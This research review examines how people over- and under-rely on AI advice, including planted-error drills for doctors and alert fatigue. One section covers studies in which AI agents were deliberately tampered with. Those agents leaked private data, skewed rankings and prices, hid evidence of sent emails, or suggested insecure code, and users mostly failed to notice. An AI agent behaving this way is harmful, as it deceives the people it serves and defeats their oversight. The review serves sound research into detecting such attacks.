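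Comparing doctors who have the draft with doctors who don't gives a baseline for the group, but not for each doctor. To get individual baselines, testers can ask each doctor about the dose a few weeks earlier, among other questions, and then score only those who got it right. This comes close to measuring RSR, but the earlier question may remind the doctor of the answer. Testers can also choose errors that take no expertise to spot, such as a patient's age of 47 in the draft when the record on the same screen shows 74.

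A doctor who over-relied by this definition may still have had a sensible checking habit. Suppose that careful reading adds 30 seconds to each of 50 emails a day. Over 20 working days, the doctor spends an extra 500 minutes, or more than eight hours, and encounters one planted error. The value of that extra checking depends on how often the AI makes real mistakes and how much harm they do, and a drill measures neither. A hospital would need to audit a sample of ordinary drafts before concluding that its doctors check too little.

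### How many drills it takes

At 50 emails a day and one drill per 1,000 emails, a doctor meets one drill every 20 working days. To estimate a doctor's miss rate to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, a tester needs this many drills:

- Number of drills = 1.96² × miss rate × (1 − miss rate) ÷ 0.1²

The tester needs the most drills, about 96, when the miss rate is 50%. Those would take 1,920 working days, or more than eight years, and by then the doctor would be using a different AI system. If the true miss rate is 20%, the tester still needs about 61 drills.

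An employer can learn little about one doctor from a year of drills. A doctor gets 12 drills in 240 working days. One who misses 20% of errors in the long run has about a one-in-five chance of missing four or more of the 12, and one who misses 50% has almost the same chance of missing four or fewer. An employer that sent everyone with four misses on a course would therefore be choosing partly by luck.

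The assumption of 50 emails a day is rough. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* estimates that a typical American primary care doctor gets about 150 inbox messages of all kinds per day. If AI drafted a reply to every one, drills would happen three times as often. But doctors leave many drafts unused, and the tester can't count an unused draft as a pass, because the doctor may never have read it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. If a doctor uses one draft in five and the errors fall at random, the wait between useful drills grows from 20 working days to about 100.

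Investigators could instead plant errors more often. If one in 50 emails contained a planted error, a doctor would receive one every working day and reach 96 in 96 days. However, someone who finds an error every day will come to expect them, and the test will no longer measure how they behave when errors are rare.

Drills are much better suited to measuring groups than individual doctors. At the original rate, a department of 100 doctors produces five drills a day, so it reaches 96 in about four weeks. If two such departments have miss rates of 40% and 60%, a tester needs roughly 130 drills in each, or 26 working days, for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller differences take far longer to detect. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,095 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a five-point difference in phishing failures. That many drills per department would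 take 419 working days, and somewhat more in practice because repeated drills on the same doctors give less information than drills on different doctors. A hospital could use drills to find out whether a new screen layout halves the number of missed errors, but it could hardly use them to rank its doctors.

### When the advice is almost always wrong

Researchers can get around the shortage of errors by choosing questions that the AI is known to get wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, did this in five online experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some participants had no help, and others had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model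 that got nearly all of these questions wrong.

Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with pre-recorded wrong answers and found rates of 44% and 3%.

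The other three experiments added a payment rule for half the participants, who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Experiment 2 also asked how confident people were, experiment 3 dropped that question and repeated the payment rule before every film question, and experiment 4 displayed the AI's advice automatically.

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
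|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

These results can separate over-reliance from ignorance because the experiments included a group without AI. In experiment 4, without money at stake, wrong answers rose from 38% without AI to 92% with it. Of that 54-point increase, 34 points came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer and 20 from people who would otherwise have been right. A test that recorded only right and wrong answers would have grouped people who admitted ignorance with those who guessed badly. People with AI were also much more confident in their answers, even though those answers were worse. In experiment 2, without money at stake, their average confidence was 75.9 out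 of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without AI.

Making participants lose money for wrong answers helped a little. They asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in experiment 3), and those with AI gave more correct answers. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but none of the three experiments confirmed this. Under the payment rule, participants should answer only when they are more than 50% sure. At the rates in experiment 4, those with AI would lose about 39 cents on average over the six questions, and those without it about 4 cents. The stakes were small, however, and a doctor who could harm a patient or lose a licence might respond differently.

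Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's deference can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. The AI was unreliable on these questions, but participants had no way of knowing in advance that someone had picked questions it would fail. If AI had usually answered their questions correctly before, it was reasonable to expect the same here. The experiments show that people did not notice when the AI was wrong, which is narrower than showing that they trust AI too much in general.

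Such a selected set of questions also can't show how often AI misleads people in everyday use. If the model had been right on 90% of the questions, people who followed it would have gone from about 28% correct to 90%, and the disappearance of "I don't know" would have been mostly beneficial. The researchers deliberately used a weak model. Newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) often answered the same questions correctly, although all three failed when asked which vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. The researchers have not tested whether people decline to answer just as rarely when the AI is usually right. People probably would, since they would have even more reason to trust it.

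Workplace drills could also offer an "I don't know" option. If an email system let doctors mark a draft "not sure, ask a colleague", investigators could distinguish a doctor who doubted the wrong dose from one who sent the draft without hesitation.

### Do planted errors teach people anything?

Hunter and colleagues hope that drills will also make people more careful, and they offer phishing simulations as a possible business model. In these simulations, an employee who clicks the link in a fake scam email usually lands on a page with advice on spotting the next one. But *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), an ETH Zurich study that followed more than 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months, found that training after a failed test did not make employees more resilient and could even make them more likely to fall for later phishing emails.

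UC San Diego Health randomly divided staff into five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails. Staff who clicked saw different kinds of training page in four of the groups and only an error message in the fifth. Ho and colleagues found that the trained groups failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often on average. One reason is that few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24%. People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The researchers doubt that carefulness explains the whole difference, because people who completed a plain-text page showed no such improvement.

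All five groups in the San Diego trial kept receiving fake emails, so it tested the training pages, not the effect of sending the emails. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up by the Zurich team, attributes the benefit of phishing training to the periodic reminder it provides. Employees rarely read the content, and even the most susceptible seemed to lack attention rather than knowledge. Ho and colleagues add that people who received training in the follow-up did no better than those who received only an email warning of consequences for future failures. If doctors are similar, telling them that they missed a planted error may help a little, and training them afterwards may add almost nothing.

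The San Diego results also support the case against using drills to pick out vulnerable individuals. In the first month, 9.7% of staff clicked on a fake link. By the eighth month, 56% had done so at least once. Training only the staff who failed the first test would therefore have missed more than four in five of those who eventually failed.

Other measures did better in Zurich. Lain and colleagues found that warnings on suspicious emails worked well, and that employees who reported such emails helped the company detect new attacks quickly without creating too much work. Similarly, a hospital's software could mark any dose in an AI draft that differs from the patient's record, and one doctor's report of a wrong dose could prompt a check of similar drafts across the hospital. The hospital could then plant errors to test whether the warnings and reports work.

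Airport security uses a more intensive version of the drill, called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Officers then learn whether they caught the fake. Many countries require it because real threats are too rare to keep officers alert and because it measures their performance. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that EU rules lead many airports to retrain officers with low scores, who must then pass a test before they can screen bags again.

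At the European airport in that study, officers caught 88% of the fakes. But 51 officers who rated a sample of 600 images judged 34% of them unrealistic, including 65% of the images of loose items in trays and 8% of those of bags. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. Even if officers had caught every unrealistic fake, they would still have caught about 82% of the others, so the flaws can't account for much of the high score. However, an officer who learns to look for odd-looking images is practising the wrong skill. A doctor could also learn to recognise the style of planted errors, especially if a model wrote them all with the same instruction.

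Riz à Porta and colleagues did not test whether the fakes make officers better at finding real weapons. Laboratory experiments by Becker and colleagues provide better evidence that planted targets can improve detection. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the displays. The students missed fewer of the original Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with planted Ts, or a block of 50 in which half had a T, and gave feedback after each. Later experiments suggested that planted targets helped by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone. They helped mainly with targets that resembled the planted ones. In a hospital, planting wrong doses might therefore make doctors better at noticing wrong doses but no better at noticing a missing allergy.

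The planted Ts raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Altering one email in a thousand would hardly change how common errors seem, so drills at the rate Hunter and colleagues suggest probably won't teach doctors by making errors seem more common. A hospital could keep the rare, unannounced drills for measurement and have doctors practice on a short set of drafts full of varied errors in a separate training session.

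## Do users notice when an AI agent has been tampered with?

A doctor who checks an AI-drafted email can see the whole email. Users see much less of the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser or an email account. If the doctor asks an agent to deal with the morning's messages, it may read 30 emails, look up a dozen records, send replies, book appointments and then display a two-line summary, leaving the doctor to supervise work they did not see.

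Agents usually keep a log of their steps, but logs are hard to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology firm use a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two. Participants found the full log long and repetitive. In a later study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped another 12 people find errors faster but not meaningfully more accurately, and those who missed an error were more confident than before.

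Users therefore take shortcuts. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describes software developers who treat passed tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. Developers also assume that an agent will follow its plan, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). These habits may work well enough while errors are accidental. But an attacker can alter the information an agent reads, its memory or its tools, so that it still does its job but part of its work serves the attacker. A tampered agent is more dangerous because the attacker can choose a kind of error that the usual checks miss.

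Security researchers have mostly asked whether such attacks fool the AI. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (*Position*, 2025) searched a list of 9,275 papers on attacks against AI and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors.

### The HAT-Lab study

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested users on a platform they built called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory). They recruited 303 participants online, 89% of whom had a degree. The platform's nine scenarios included ranking job applicants, preparing a medical report, reviewing code, answering email and comparing transport prices. Each participant completed three of them with an agent's help in a session of about 40 minutes.

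The researchers tampered with the agent in every task. Depending on the scenario, it might favour one job applicant, overstate a patient's symptoms, leak private information or inflate a competitor's price. The tampering worked in 98.9% of trial runs, so nearly every participant would have encountered it.

Each participant also saw one of three warnings about AI risks. Afterwards, participants answered a neutral question about whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. Both "yes" and "unsure" counted as noticing.

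| Warning | When it appeared | Group size in the paper's text | Group size in its results table | Noticed something odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Once, at the start | 101 | 183 | 8.6% |
| Reminder | Beside every response | 103 | 60 | 20.0% |
| Alert | As an interruption, when output was suspicious | 99 | 60 | 25.0% |

Li and colleagues give two sets of group sizes without explaining why. Their overall noticing rate of 14.1% fits only the second set, because the first (101, 103 and 99) would give 17.8%. The text describes random assignment to balanced groups, but if the researchers recruited extra people for the disclaimer group, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

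The percentages also appear to be shares of tasks, although the paper presents them as shares of participants. If 183 people did three tasks each, noticing something in 47 of the 549 tasks gives 8.6%, but no whole number of people out of 183 gives that percentage. The results look better when counted by person, since Li and colleagues class 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed something, presumably in at least one task.

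Noticing something odd is much easier than working out what happened. Participants in the disclaimer group correctly described the attack in only 2.7% of tasks. The paper's introduction gives this as the figure for users in general, but the figure for participants who got the interrupting alert appears to be 17.2%.

Beforehand, 75.9% of participants said they often double-checked AI output, and 75.3% were confident they could spot problems. Neither answer strongly predicted whether they noticed tampering. Participants noticed it in 8.3% of tasks if they had said they checked often, and in 8.2% if they had said they checked less often.

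The reminder and the alert both did better than the disclaimer by more than chance would readily explain. Only 24% of people shown the disclaimer confirmed having seen it, so most of that group effectively had no warning. The evidence that the alert works better than the reminder is weak. If each group did 180 tasks, the counts are 45 for the alert and 36 for the reminder, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

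### Why people missed the tampering

Li and colleagues drew six patterns from participants' comments. The first is absorption in the task, which they call task-focused tunnelling. One IT professional was "more focused on solving problems" and so missed the warnings. Other participants checked the first few results and trusted the rest, and some relaxed as the agent kept doing well. Some knew about the risks but accepted them because the agent was so useful. Others assumed that an agent that performed well must also be secure, and some took the security warnings as a sign that the system was trustworthy.

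The paper argues that these patterns reinforce each other. Users check a useful agent less closely, see nothing go wrong, and eventually stop judging its work. This is plausible, but the study did not follow anyone through such a sequence, and three tasks in 40 minutes left little time for one to develop. People who never suspected anything may also misjudge why they didn't.

Participants who reported low trust in the agent's work during the task noticed tampering in 23.2% of tasks, compared with 7.0% for those who reported higher trust. They gave these ratings after the task, so seeing something odd may have lowered their trust, rather than low trust helping them notice it. The 85 people who noticed something had started with slightly lower trust (3.68 out of 5, against 3.96 for the rest), but initial trust made almost no difference in the task-by-task analysis.

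Some of the tampering may also have left little for a careful person to find, unlike a strange spelling in a cover letter. In the email scenario, the agent deleted the evidence of what it had sent, so a participant who checked the mailbox afterwards could have found nothing wrong.

### Do experts do worse?

Li and colleagues report an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals noticed tampering less often than other participants. In the disclaimer group, the rates were 6.8% for 69 professionals and 9.6% for 114 others. Li and colleagues explain that experts examine the quality of an agent's output but take for granted how the agent produced it.

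The gap between professionals and others could easily be due to chance. If the percentages are shares of people, a sample of 69 professionals and 114 others would show a gap at least this large more than half the time even if both were equally good at noticing. If they are shares of tasks, professionals noticed in 14 of 207 and others in 33 of 342, and chance would produce such a gap about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval then runs from professionals noticing 7.5 percentage points less often to 1.7 points more often. That interval is too narrow because three answers from the same person are not independent. Professionals also had lower rates in the other two groups, but pooling all three gives 12.3% for professionals and 15.2% for others, a difference that chance could also explain.

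The label "expert" is also imprecise. The professionals were participants with IT and technical jobs, whose training was of little use for comparing transport prices. On the two coding tasks, where their training should have helped, they noticed tampering 0% and 9.1% of the time, compared with 8.1% and 13.5% for the other participants. But Li and colleagues steered those tasks toward people with relevant backgrounds, so the other participants were not ordinary users. The 8.1% and 13.5% could also represent as few as three and five people out of 37.

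The paper has better evidence about education. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed tampering in 4.6% of tasks, compared with 10.7% for those with less education, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large, even allowing for the ten factors the researchers tested. This analysis may also have treated each person's answers as independent of one another. The result is worth testing again, but it doesn't support the claim about technical experts, because people can hold an advanced degree without being skilled at reviewing code.

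*Looks Fine to Me*, a laboratory study by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (October 2026), found the opposite of the paradox. Thirty-six people supervised a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks missed. Beginners fixed 16.7% of these hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Only six participants were beginners and seven advanced, and they rated their own skill, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents, as distinct from programming, made no detectable difference.

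Knowing the subject probably helps users notice faults in work they can inspect and understand, but one experiment suggests that it is not enough by itself. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave 20 professional developers one of two deliberately corrupted coding assistants and ten others no assistant. For one weakness, all eight security specialists with an assistant either included the version it suggested or introduced a similar one of their own, while two of the 12 other developers avoided both. Among those whose assistant wrote whole passages of code, two of four specialists avoided a different weakness, compared with one of six others. Several specialists knew about the risks but concentrated on getting the code to work in the time available.

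### Noticing, acting and avoiding harm

HAT-Lab measured what people said they had noticed, which may differ from what they did. A participant could find a cover letter odd and submit it anyway, or correct a mistake without reporting it. People's actions matter more for security because, as Fan and colleagues argue, an attack on an AI system that advises people succeeds only if the wrong output ends up in the final decision.

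People can avoid manipulation more often even when they notice it less. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example with pre-selected settings or hidden terms. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of an agent doing eight others. As supervisors, they avoided ten of the 16 types of manipulation more often than when working alone, four equally often and two less often. Yet they reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone.

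People often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, without having spotted the trick on the page. They also looked mainly at whatever the agent had selected and overlooked the rest of the page. A questionnaire like HAT-Lab's would have shown people doing worse when they supervised the agent. People lost nothing by stopping the agent in this study, but someone who needs a train ticket might let it carry on.

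Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants made some check beyond the required one in 65 of 71 cases with a hidden mistake. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that exposed the mistake, for instance by running the code on an example that revealed it. They misread that evidence in five of those cases, and in another four they recognised the mistake but failed to fix it. They fixed 28 mistakes in all, including two they found in other ways. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the mistake, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

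The programmers' success rate of 39% is much higher than HAT-Lab's noticing rates, but the two studies used different tasks. The programmers had a written list of requirements and a place to test the code, and they knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. The mistakes also resembled ordinary bugs rather than attacks. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the result depends largely on which fault the researchers choose, as it does with planted errors in ordinary advice.

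HAT-Lab also lacked two useful comparisons. Participants did no tasks with an untampered agent, so nobody knows how often they would have answered "unsure" when nothing was wrong, and some of the improvement with reminders and alerts could be general suspicion. Nor did anyone do the tasks without an agent, so the study can't show how many people over-relied by delegating work they would have done better themselves. Oh and colleagues did include a group with no assistant, and nine in ten of those developers produced one common weakness, as did nine in ten developers using the assistant that wrote whole passages of code. The assistant clearly did harm with another weakness, which 80% of the developers using it produced, compared with 11% of those with no assistant.

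Tampering can change people's decisions. In *The Illusion of Choice*, researchers corrupted both the sources an AI system consulted and its instructions for presenting them. People's accuracy on an artificial task with known right answers fell by up to 50 percentage points. The experiment did not measure whether people suspected tampering, so it does not confirm HAT-Lab's rates.

HAT-Lab's participants earned about €6 for a session and had no personal stake in the emails or job applicants. All of them rated the tasks as at least moderately realistic, but people might check an agent more carefully when it could leak their own medical history. They might also check less after months without trouble, which a 40-minute session can't reproduce.

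### Alerts outside the laboratory

The interrupting alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, and the researchers knew that every task involved an attack. A real system would lack that knowledge and have to detect the tampering itself, so it would miss some attacks and raise false alarms. Even with the alert, participants reported nothing odd in three-quarters of tasks.

Alerts seemed to help most on tasks that people could check easily. For cover letters, 6.3% of participants noticed the attack with the disclaimer and 40% with the alert. For web searches, the share rose from 9.8% to 50%. For transport bookings and email, which take longer to verify, it reached only 15% with the alert. Each alert figure probably comes from about 20 people. Among participants who noticed nothing, those who had seen reminders or alerts often trusted AI more afterward, so a warning may do some harm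 when people still miss the attack.

People also switch off interruptions that come too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, approval requests showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the files.

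Finding an error may not keep people alert for long either. Over 90% of HAT-Lab participants who noticed something after seeing reminders or alerts said they would be more careful in future. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

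A better alert would give the user something specific to check. If a doctor's agent is about to send a patient's heart condition to an airline, an alert that shows the recipient and the sentence disclosing the condition lets the doctor see the problem in a few seconds, whereas a message that the action "may be risky" leaves the doctor to investigate.

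## How can a test find people who ignore good advice?

Ignoring good AI advice can be harder to notice than following bad advice. If a doctor acts on a wrong AI-suggested dose, the patient may fall ill, which may prompt an investigation. But when a doctor dismisses a correct warning about a blood clot, the system may record only a click, and if the patient gets worse, the disease looks like the only cause. Planting errors in the AI's output can't reveal under-reliance, because a person who rejects everything the AI produces will catch every error.

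Some researchers also consider under-reliance less dangerous than over-reliance. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of Indian community health workers, concentrates on over-reliance partly for this reason. A worker who rejects a right answer can still rely on her training, supervisors and peers, so at worst she is no better off than without the AI, but if she accepts a wrong answer she may give the wrong dose. This argument depends on how good the usual care is. If usual care would have missed a clot that the AI detected, rejecting the AI's advice could harm the patient as much as a wrong dose.

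### Planting right advice

Testers can give correct advice that contradicts the user's first answer, instead of planting an error. They pick cases that people often get wrong and count how many users switch to the correct answer. RAIR measures this.

Some people would have corrected themselves anyway, so the test needs a control group that reviews the case again without advice. Suppose 100 doctors in each group start with the wrong diagnosis. If 60 correct it after seeing the advice and 20 correct it after a second look alone, the advice helped about 40. Testers also need cases where the first answer is right and the advice is wrong. Otherwise, someone who changes their answer whenever the advice disagrees will look like a good judge of advice.

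Another control is to attribute the same advice to a different source. If people reject it from "the AI" but accept it from "a colleague", they distrust the source. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human but agreed with it just as often, so a test that recorded only their choices would have missed the difference.

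Testers also need to establish the right answer independently of the AI. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared an AI's output with radiologists' reports on 650 scans and found at least one discrepancy in 546. A chest specialist who reviewed the discrepancies sided with the original report in all but two. A tester who assumed the AI was correct would have mistaken good judgement for under-reliance in nearly every case.

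Once testers know that people are rejecting right advice, they can vary the conditions to find out why:

| Possible cause | What testers change or record | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust after an error | Whether people first see the AI make a mistake | People who saw the mistake reject more right advice later |
| Overconfidence | How sure people are of their first answer | People reject most right advice when they are sure but wrong |
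| Too many false alarms | How many false alarms come before a real one | People dismiss the real alarm more often after many false ones |
| A sound judgement that checking isn't worth the time | The time a check takes and the harm it could prevent | People check more when checks are quicker or the danger is greater |

### Distrust after an error

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than a person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of one cause. In the first, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done. Beforehand, some watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw the true results, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus.

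People would have earned more by using the model's predictions, an average of $1.78 compared with $1.38 for their own. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform them. Those who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no results. The two groups were about equally confident in their own predictions (2.60 and 2.70), so overconfidence does not explain the difference.

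The second study separated the two causes by changing people's confidence in themselves instead. All 206 participants saw both sets of results, but some could earn their bonus with much less precise predictions. The easier target raised their confidence in themselves (3.20, compared with 2.67 for the rest) but not noticeably in the model, and they chose the model less often. In both studies, people rated their confidence after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice. They also had to pick one source for all ten paid predictions, which is closer to delegating a task than to rejecting a single piece of advice.

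*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that others have cited the 2015 paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although it studied the effect of seeing algorithms err. People's general aversion to algorithms seems weak. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion among consumers of about a fifth of a standard deviation. It concluded that resistance depends strongly on context and often results from how researchers study it. An MIT Sloan article on another review, of 163 studies, notes that people readily prefer AI to human experts for forecasting stock trends.

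Losing confidence after an error can also be reasonable. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found that people would pay less to use an AI tool after seeing it make more mistakes. That is reasonable if those mistakes predict future ones. To call this under-reliance, testers have to show that people would still have done better with the tool.

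### Overconfidence and a second AI that agrees

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players competing in nine teams. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%.

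Teams missed 3.9% of their chances for help, meaning that they started with a wrong answer and failed to adopt a right one from an AI. They abandoned 1.7% of their own right answers. The chances they missed were concentrated in a few situations:

| Situation when the team was wrong and an AI could have helped | Cases | Help missed |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 998 | 3.9% |
| Team was unsure | 820 | 1.1% |
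| Team was confident | 178 | 16.9% |
| Neither AI agreed with the team's wrong answer | 967 | 2.0% |
| One AI agreed with the team's wrong answer | 31 | 64.5% |

The 64.5% represents only 20 cases, but they are about half of all the cases where teams missed helpful advice. Gor and colleagues attribute them to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Yet the teams may have been sensible to keep an answer that one AI agreed with. At least one AI agreed with the team on 604 of its right answers, and the two AIs agreed with each other on at most 421 of those, so in at least 183 cases one AI agreed with the team and the other was wrong. When only one AI agreed with the team, the dissenting AI was therefore right at most about one time in seven. Switching to the dissenting AI's answer every time would have lost the teams far more right answers than it gained.

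The headline rates also make under-reliance look like the bigger problem, largely because an AI had usually supported the team's right answers. Teams abandoned a right answer that neither AI supported in eight of 62 cases (12.9%). When they had a wrong answer that neither AI supported, they failed to use the help only 2.0% of the time. All these rates are approximate because their denominators add up to 1,664, while the paper reports 1,440 decisions.

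In another part of the game, the AIs could answer without consulting anyone, and teams could mute them. One team asked to mute an AI immediately after it answered a question about Christ with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. Teams usually muted later than ideal, but in the 18% of cases where they muted too early, they were early by almost half a round.

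### False alarms and alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means that people receive so many alerts that they stop giving each one proper attention. Suppose 1 case in 100 is dangerous, and an alert catches 90% of dangerous cases but also fires on 10% of safe ones. In 1,000 cases:

- 10 are dangerous, and the alert catches 9 of them.
- 990 are safe, and the alert fires on 99 of them.
- The alert therefore fires 108 times, and 9 of those alerts, or 1 in 12, are real.

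A doctor who dismisses all 108 alerts is right 99 times. If a proper check takes two minutes, checking every alert would take 24 minutes for each dangerous case found. That is well worth it for a clot that could kill the patient, but perhaps not for a drug combination that might cause a mild rash. A quick glance to rule out the obvious false alarms may be a reasonable compromise. A hospital that counted every dismissal as under-reliance would record 108 failures, though only nine of them rejected a correct warning.

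How much users should trust an AI system's alerts depends partly on how common the condition is where they work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) cites pooled results for AI systems that look for blood clots in the lungs. These systems flag 88% of scans with a clot and clear 86% of those without. If 1 scan in 100 showed a clot, about 1 alert in 17 would be real, compared with slightly more than half of alerts if 15 in 100 did.

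### What clinicians do with AI findings

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced clot-detecting AI. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have started deferring to it. The rejection rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

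People with the same override rate can also have different habits. Radiologists who moved their cursor over only 8% of the alerts, a sign of how often they looked at them, agreed with 81% of the AI's clot findings, and so did those who moved it over 45%. Radiologists in between, at 26%, agreed with 91%. The paper suggests that the least engaged radiologists were bypassing the alerts and the most engaged were vetting them. If so, a hospital that wanted fewer overrides would need to get the least engaged to look at the alerts, and might do harm by pressing the most engaged to agree.

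Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had a better way to judge whether radiologists should have followed the AI's advice. They compared 227 radiologists' assessments of past patients' chest X-rays with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. In one version of the experiment, each radiologist assessed the same case with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. This gave a baseline for each radiologist without having them settle on an answer just before they saw the advice.

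The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but it did not improve their accuracy on average. They moved toward its predictions but gave them too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the predictions as independent of that judgement, although both were based on the same X-ray. The AI helped when it was highly confident and made them less accurate when it was uncertain. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the underweighting, but they would still treat its predictions as independent evidence.

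Other clinicians have good reason to reject AI findings. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76. A radiologist working alone is probably less reliable than a majority, so individual rejections may be right less often.

### Why both kinds of test have to run together

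A remedy for over-reliance can help people catch more planted errors simply by making them reject more advice, right or wrong. Suppose an AI advises doctors on 1,000 cases and is wrong in 20. The doctors catch half of the errors and reject 5% of the right advice. After the hospital sends out a stern warning about AI mistakes, they catch 80% of the errors but reject 35% of the right advice.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
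|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right advice rejected | 49 of 980 | 343 of 980 |

The gap between the rejection rates for wrong and right advice is 45 percentage points both before and after the warning, which suggests that doctors have become more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart. A test with only planted errors would not show this, and the warning would look like a success.

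Testing only with right advice can mislead just as badly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI. Some saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications. The extra verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The change came from cases where the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. The paper also cites an experiment with the opposite effect, in which a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not the AI was right.

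People can be more selective in their scepticism. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI rather than a person. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified.

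A hospital that runs reliance drills could therefore include simulated cases where the AI correctly points out something the doctor missed, and report how often the same doctors reject correct advice and wrong advice. It would also have to decide how much good advice it is willing to lose. In the example above, the warning leads doctors to reject 49 pieces of correct advice for each extra error they catch. That may be acceptable if the error is a fatal dose and each rejection takes a few seconds of retyping, but not if the rejected advice would have helped the doctor find a clot.

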